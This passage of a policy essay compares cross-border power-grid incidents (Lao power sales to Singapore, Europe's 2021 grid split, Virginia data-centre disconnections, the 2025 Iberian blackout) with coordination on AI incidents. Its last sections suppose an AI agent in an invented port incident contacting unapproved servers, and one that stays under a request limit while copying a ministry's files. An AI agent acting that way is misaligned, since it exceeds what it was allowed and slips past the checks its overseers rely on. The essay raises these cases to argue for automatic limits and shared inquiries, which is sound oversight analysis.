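Europe started the same way. Its grid companies formed an association in 1951, and France, West Germany and Switzerland connected their grids in the Swiss town of Laufenburg in 1958. The companies relied on their own common rules for decades. The European Union made many of these rules binding only after the grid split apart in November 2006 and more than 15 million households lost power.

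### Selling Lao power to Singapore

On 23 June 2022, Laos began selling Singapore up to 100 MW of hydropower through Thailand and Malaysia over existing lines. Électricité du Laos, the state utility, contracted to sell the power to Keppel, a Singaporean company. The Thai and Malaysian utilities contracted to carry it for a transit fee, known as a wheeling charge. Laos put power into the Thai grid, Thailand sent the same amount to Malaysia, and Malaysia sent it on to Singapore, so the utilities did not have to track particular electrons.

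ASEAN had endorsed the idea in 2014, eight years before the first delivery. Southeast Asia Infrastructure's *Unlocking regional power trade* attributes some of the delay to talks over transmission charges. In the meantime, Laos, Thailand and Malaysia gained experience with an earlier version of the project. From 2018 to 2021, Laos sold up to 100 MW to Malaysia through Thailand, according to *LTMS-PIP*, a page by Malaysia's electricity market operator, Single Buyer.

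The four countries had traded only 266 million kilowatt-hours by April 2024, according to *Laos-Thailand-Malaysia-Singapore (LTMS) Interconnection and its Prospect* (Sangpetch, 2024), a presentation by an official of the Thai utility EGAT. A constant flow of 100 MW would have delivered about six times as much over the same period.

The trade stopped after the contracts expired in June 2024. Keppel and the Lao utility renewed theirs within days, but Singapore could not agree on terms with Thailand and Malaysia. Government sources cited in The Star's *Singapore-Laos clean power deal stuck over transmission* (2024) blamed disagreements over how to transmit the power and how much Singapore would buy.

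In September 2024 Singapore's regulator raised the project's limit to 200 MW by adding supplies from Malaysia. In October 2025 the four energy ministers praised the success of trade from both Laos and Malaysia, according to MTI's *Sixth Joint Statement of Lao PDR-Thailand-Malaysia-Singapore Power Integration Project* (2025). But the Lao trade had ended in 2024, as Argus Media's *Laos-Singapore renewable power trade resumes* (2026) confirms, and the utilities did not sign the new transit agreement for Lao power until 14 January 2026 (EGAT, 2026). By then the Lao trade had been suspended for almost 19 months.

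The lines worked, but two countries in the middle had not agreed to let the power through. No source cites a technical failure as the cause. An AI incident channel that relied on a third country to forward warnings could fail for the same reason, so each pair of governments that might need to warn each other has good reason to set up direct contacts.

Power trade between two countries remains easier to arrange than trade among several. In August 2026 Singapore gave conditional approval for 900 MW of imports directly from Peninsular Malaysia, more than four times the limit of the four-country project. Companies from Laos and Singapore proposed another 500 MW in October, and the Lao partner said the main obstacle would be the contracts that authorise power to cross borders (Ang, *Proposal to import 500MW of renewable electricity from Laos to S'pore mooted*, 2026). Singapore and the World Bank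 have begun a three-year programme that will cover transit arrangements (Xinhua, *Singapore, World Bank launch 3-year ASEAN power grid partnership*, 2026).

A distant fault poses only a modest physical risk to Singapore. EGAT's 300 MW link with Malaysia uses direct current, so a fault in Laos would not pull down Singapore's frequency through it. Singapore could lose the 100 MW it was buying, which is less than 1 per cent of its generating capacity.

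### When Europe's grid split in two

Continental Europe is far more exposed, because almost all of its countries share one frequency. On 8 January 2021, warm weather and the Orthodox Christmas holiday had lowered demand in the Balkans, while it was cold farther west, so a lot of power was flowing north-west. ENTSO-E's *Continental Europe Synchronous Area Separation on 08 January 2021* (2021), the official inquiry published by the European association of grid operators, reconstructs what happened:

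| Central European Time | Event |
|---|---|
| 12.00–14.00 | Alarms sound in Croatia's control centre over the current through a switch at the Ernestinovo substation. Staff consider it stable because their forecast shows no overload |
| Just after 14.00 | The current rises above the forecast, and staff discuss what to do |
| 14.04.25 | The switch overloads and disconnects automatically |
| Within about a minute | The power shifts to other equipment, which overloads too. A Serbian line disconnects, and within 20 seconds so do all the remaining lines from the Romanian–Ukrainian border to the Adriatic |
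| 15.08 | Operators reconnect the two halves |

The north-west was suddenly short of about 5,800 MW, and the south-east had a surplus of the same size. Frequency fell by 0.06 Hz per second in the north-west, to a low of 49.74 Hz, and rose by 0.3 Hz per second in the south-east, to a peak of 50.6 Hz. By the formula above, this fivefold difference means the south-east had about a fifth as much energy stored in its spinning machines.

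Automatic systems made the urgent corrections. They disconnected industrial companies that had agreed to this by contract, which cut demand by about 1,300 MW in France and 400 MW in Italy. Direct-current links brought in up to 535 MW from the Nordic grid and 60 MW from Britain. In Turkey, which had too much power, another automatic system shut off 975 MW of generation and prevented a local blackout.

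Staff at the grid operators then took over. They posted warnings on a shared status system introduced after the 2006 split, and five large operators confirmed the separation in a call. The rules made Romania's operator responsible for coordinating the south-east, but it was busy with faults on its own grid, so Serbia's operator did it instead. Serbia is outside the European Union, but its grid has eight borders and its operator could talk to almost everyone affected. Croatia's operator led the reconnection. The split caused no major loss of supply or damage.

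The response also had weaknesses. About 5,200 MW of generation disconnected during the split, including some that national rules required to stay connected. The inquiry warned that a larger disturbance would disconnect much more generation.

European rules sort grid incidents by severity, and this one was serious enough to require a joint inquiry. The panel included operators and regulators from several countries, and its chair came from an operator that the split had not affected. It published its final report, with 22 recommendations, in July 2021, just over six months after the event.

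The panel found that Croatia's computer model of its grid, which it shared for regional safety calculations, had left out the switch that failed. Neither Croatia's automatic checks nor its neighbours could detect how dangerous the flow had become. It recommended that operators model such switches, exchange their safety settings with neighbours and decide in advance what staff should do at each level of alarm.

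### How AI enters the grid

The Croatian forecast came from conventional software, but an AI forecast could cause trouble in the same way. Staff had an alarm in front of them, but for two hours they believed a reassuring forecast instead. An AI model trained on data that left out the same switch would have produced an equally reassuring forecast.

Operators increasingly use machine learning to predict demand and the output of solar and wind farms. Singapore's Energy Market Authority, for example, funded a university-led project that combined machine learning with weather models to forecast solar power. Better forecasts usually help operators by reducing surprises. Giving AI direct control of switches would be riskier, because staff would have less time to catch a mistake.

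Data centres are a more immediate concern. On 10 July 2024, a fault on a transmission line in northern Virginia caused six short voltage dips in 82 seconds. Data centres protect their computers by switching to batteries and generators when the voltage is unstable, and many do so after a set number of dips. About 60 data centres disconnected from the grid at almost the same time, removing about 1,500 MW of demand. An investigation by the North American Electric Reliability Corporation found that operators had to lower the voltage, and that the data centres stayed disconnected until staff reconnected them by hand.

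Nobody lost power, because the grid of eastern North America is so large that the frequency rose by only about 0.05 Hz. If the hypothetical 10,000 MVA grid above lost the same demand, its frequency would begin to rise by 0.94 Hz per second, close to the 1 Hz per second that the European inquiry treats as a practical limit. Not all of the Virginia data centres ran AI, and no AI system malfunctioned. AI makes this kind of event more serious because companies are building many more large data centres for it, often close together.

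Training an AI model can also make electricity demand jump without a fault on the grid. Thousands of chips pause and restart together, and Meta reported in 2024 that this instantly changed the power use of one of its data centres by tens of megawatts.

Southeast Asian governments are competing for data centres, including the Philippines, whose grid suffers from bottlenecks and repeated supply warnings, as Ranosa-Joshi describes. Many data centres have gone to the southern Malaysian state of Johor, whose grid is connected to Singapore's by alternating-current cables. If a large group of data centres in Johor disconnected together, Singapore's grid frequency would rise too. The two countries could reduce the risk with a common rule on how long a data centre must stay connected through a voltage dip, much as Europe sets limits for its power plants. They wouldn't need to agree on anything about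 AI models to adopt such a rule.

### Testing the lessons on AI incidents

Automatic limits are the most useful idea to copy. A developer could use software that disconnects an AI agent as soon as it contacts a server outside an approved list or sends more than a set number of requests a minute. Either limit would have stopped the agent in the invented port incident within minutes, long before the port's staff identified its owner. French and Italian companies accept sudden disconnection because their contracts provide for it. Cloud customers could accept similar terms, with compensation for false alarms.

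However, an automatic limit protects only against the danger it measures. On 28 April 2025, voltage on the Spanish grid rose too high and power plants disconnected one after another, which raised the voltage further. Automatic systems then cut off customers to support the falling frequency, but they could not stop the collapse, and almost all of mainland Spain and Portugal lost power. Similarly, a request limit designed for the port would not stop an agent that stayed within it while copying a ministry's files.

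That blackout also shows that local disconnection can contain a failure or spread it. The lines between Spain and France disconnected automatically, so the rest of Europe was barely affected. But inside Spain, each plant that disconnected to protect itself made things worse for the others. Users of a failing AI model could cause a similar problem. If every hospital in a region switched to the same rival model in the same minute, that model might become overloaded. Hospitals would need to agree in advance which of them would switch first and which would work without AI for an hour.

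Shared inquiry would be the easiest of these practices to adopt, since governments could appoint a panel without changing any technology. They would need to agree beforehand on the threshold that triggers an inquiry. After the Medicare breach, Australia reviewed its government's conduct, and OpenAI examined its own logs. A joint panel with an outside chair could have compared the two accounts and published one set of findings for other countries.

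Europe's record suggests that expectations should be modest. The 2021 panel did not audit the grid operators' information and avoided judging liability, which probably made it easier for the operators to cooperate. Grid operators on either side of a border can check each other's measurements, but an AI developer may hold the only record of what its agent did.

Reporting a weakness doesn't fix it either. Nine days after the panel's report, the grid of Spain and Portugal separated from the rest of Europe for about an hour, and some customers lost power. The *Final report on the power system separation of Iberia from Continental Europe* (2022) by ACER, the EU agency for energy regulators, again stresses the need to keep generators from disconnecting. Nine days was too short to act on the panel's report, but disconnecting generators were still a central problem in 2025.

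### Grids have a number that AI lacks

Every operator on a connected grid can read the same frequency and knows what it should be. Operators in Croatia and France could tell without debate that 49.74 Hz was worse than normal, and their equipment could respond to the frequency alone, whatever the cause. When the frequency returned to 50 Hz, all operators could see that the grid was recovering.

AI incidents have no such number. An agent that reads a hospital's files, a model that wrongly rejects loans and a chatbot that gives dangerous advice do different kinds of harm, and no single measurement covers them all. Even for one kind of incident, the assessment depends on local rules, since the same database query may be legal in one country and count as unauthorized access in another. A severity scale of one to five gives officials a common vocabulary, but a person still has to choose the score,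 which takes far longer than eight seconds.

A falling grid frequency, like a broken cable, gives everyone affected a reason to help, but a government may feel no urgency about an AI agent that does its damage abroad.

Governments could still agree on numerical thresholds for a few narrow cases. A shared AI service's error rate, its downtime and the number of requests an agent sends are all easy to measure, and software could act on them immediately.
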